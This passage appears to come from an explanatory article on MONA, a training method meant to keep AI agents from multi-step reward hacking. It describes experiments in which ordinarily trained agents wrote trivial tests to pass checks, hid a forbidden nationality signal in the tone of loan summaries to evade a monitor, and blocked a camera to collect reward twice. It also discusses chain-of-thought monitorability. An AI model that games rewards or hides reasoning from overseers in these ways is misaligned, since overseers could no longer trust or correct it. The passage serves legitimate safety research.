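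Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a diagram of what each action can affect. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Because the agent has an incentive to influence approval, it can still benefit from misleading the overseer.

### What the experiments found

The two experiments with language models both used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each, MONA and ordinary training used the same step rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

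The programming experiment had 649 training problems and ten runs of each method. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

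In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

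The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, although a monitor rarely found nationality mentioned in its summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't.

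The monitor's penalty may not explain why the agent hid its reasoning. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it in the tone of the summary. They suspect the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent's approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in only one box.

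| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned this exploit. So MONA changed which behavior training reinforced, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

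These results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work for realistic agents. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to contain an exploit. Results from a fourth environment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

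### Why the source of approval matters

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because this influenced the frozen model's decisions.

Many PRMs get their labels from rollouts in much the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues list one of them, Math-Shepherd, among the methods that MONA rules out. Like MONA, Choudhury's AgentPRM doesn't add up later rewards, but its scores predict success, so any exploit that makes success more likely gets a higher score.

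A language model that judges each step using only the record so far is closer to what MONA requires. DM-PRM's judge doesn't meet this condition, because it sees how the attempt ended. Most methods that do meet it also combine the judge's scores with an outcome reward that credits every step, which restores the link between a step's reward and later outcomes that MONA removes. In the programming experiment, that link was enough to produce the exploit even though the agent also received step rewards.

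MONA therefore conflicts with the best-supported defence against agents exploiting a judge, which is to base the reward on a check of the finished attempt. If a program can check the result reliably, rewarding the outcome is probably safer. MONA makes more sense when the agent can influence the check, or when nobody can tell a good result from one that only looks good.

### The cost in capability

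Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, almost by definition. Ordinary agents get some of the extra reward from exploits, but some from good strategies that the overseer wouldn't have predicted. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed those players' approval for each move would probably not have learned it.

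MONA agents can still surpass their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval is an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly optimised policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. The policy picks the action after which the expert would do best, which may not be the action the expert would have taken.

Approval that accurate is hard to get. In the grid experiment, adding noise to the approval forced the agent to optimise over more steps to complete the task, which also made it more likely to block the camera. The paper advises against using MONA on current systems and recommends better monitoring first.

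The main follow-up so far, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested approval from a learned model. Heath first confirmed the figures for the grid experiment from the original team's released data, which is a weaker check than repeating the training. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict camera-blocking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

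That agent trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit anything. The classifiers also learned from labelled examples of camera-blocking, whereas MONA is meant for exploits that the overseer can't recognise. The result doesn't show whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

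### Objections and replies

An agent can fool its overseer within a single step. In the programming experiment, it could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues reply that exploits within one step are usually easier to detect, and that developers can choose steps small enough to evaluate. This is less reassuring for agents that write hundreds of lines of code in one turn, or that can mislead a judge with a one-sentence claim of success.

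Conversely, an overseer might reject good steps it doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues argue that recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one, and that the agent can explain its action before the overseer decides. But they note that explanations also make it easier to mislead the overseer. The overseer could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, though this may reintroduce exploits. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

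Rewarding written reasoning may also change what an agent writes more than what it does. When OpenAI penalised a model for stating an intention to cheat, the model mostly learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

### What developers said in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed this risk, though mostly in the context of monitoring rather than PRMs. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that being able to monitor a model's reasoning is an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, but that changes in training may weaken this ability.

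Anthropic accidentally exposed some of its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses an error that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It adds that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on monitoring this reasoning. For two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the brokerage Webull reports an Anthropic estimate of at least 2.7% of episodes and a target of less than 0.1% in future. These figures count the episodes in which the reward could have depended on the reasoning, not how much the reasoning changed.

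Anthropic said in 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it was working to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of repair adequate for now, but it depends on someone noticing the exploit.

An agent's step usually includes both its reasoning and its action, so a developer can deliberately have a PRM score both. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring could instead show the PRM only the actions and their results. The PRM might then score some steps less accurately, since it wouldn't have the agent's reasons for taking them. Training would also still put some pressure on the reasoning, because it reinforces whatever reasoning came before a highly scored action.
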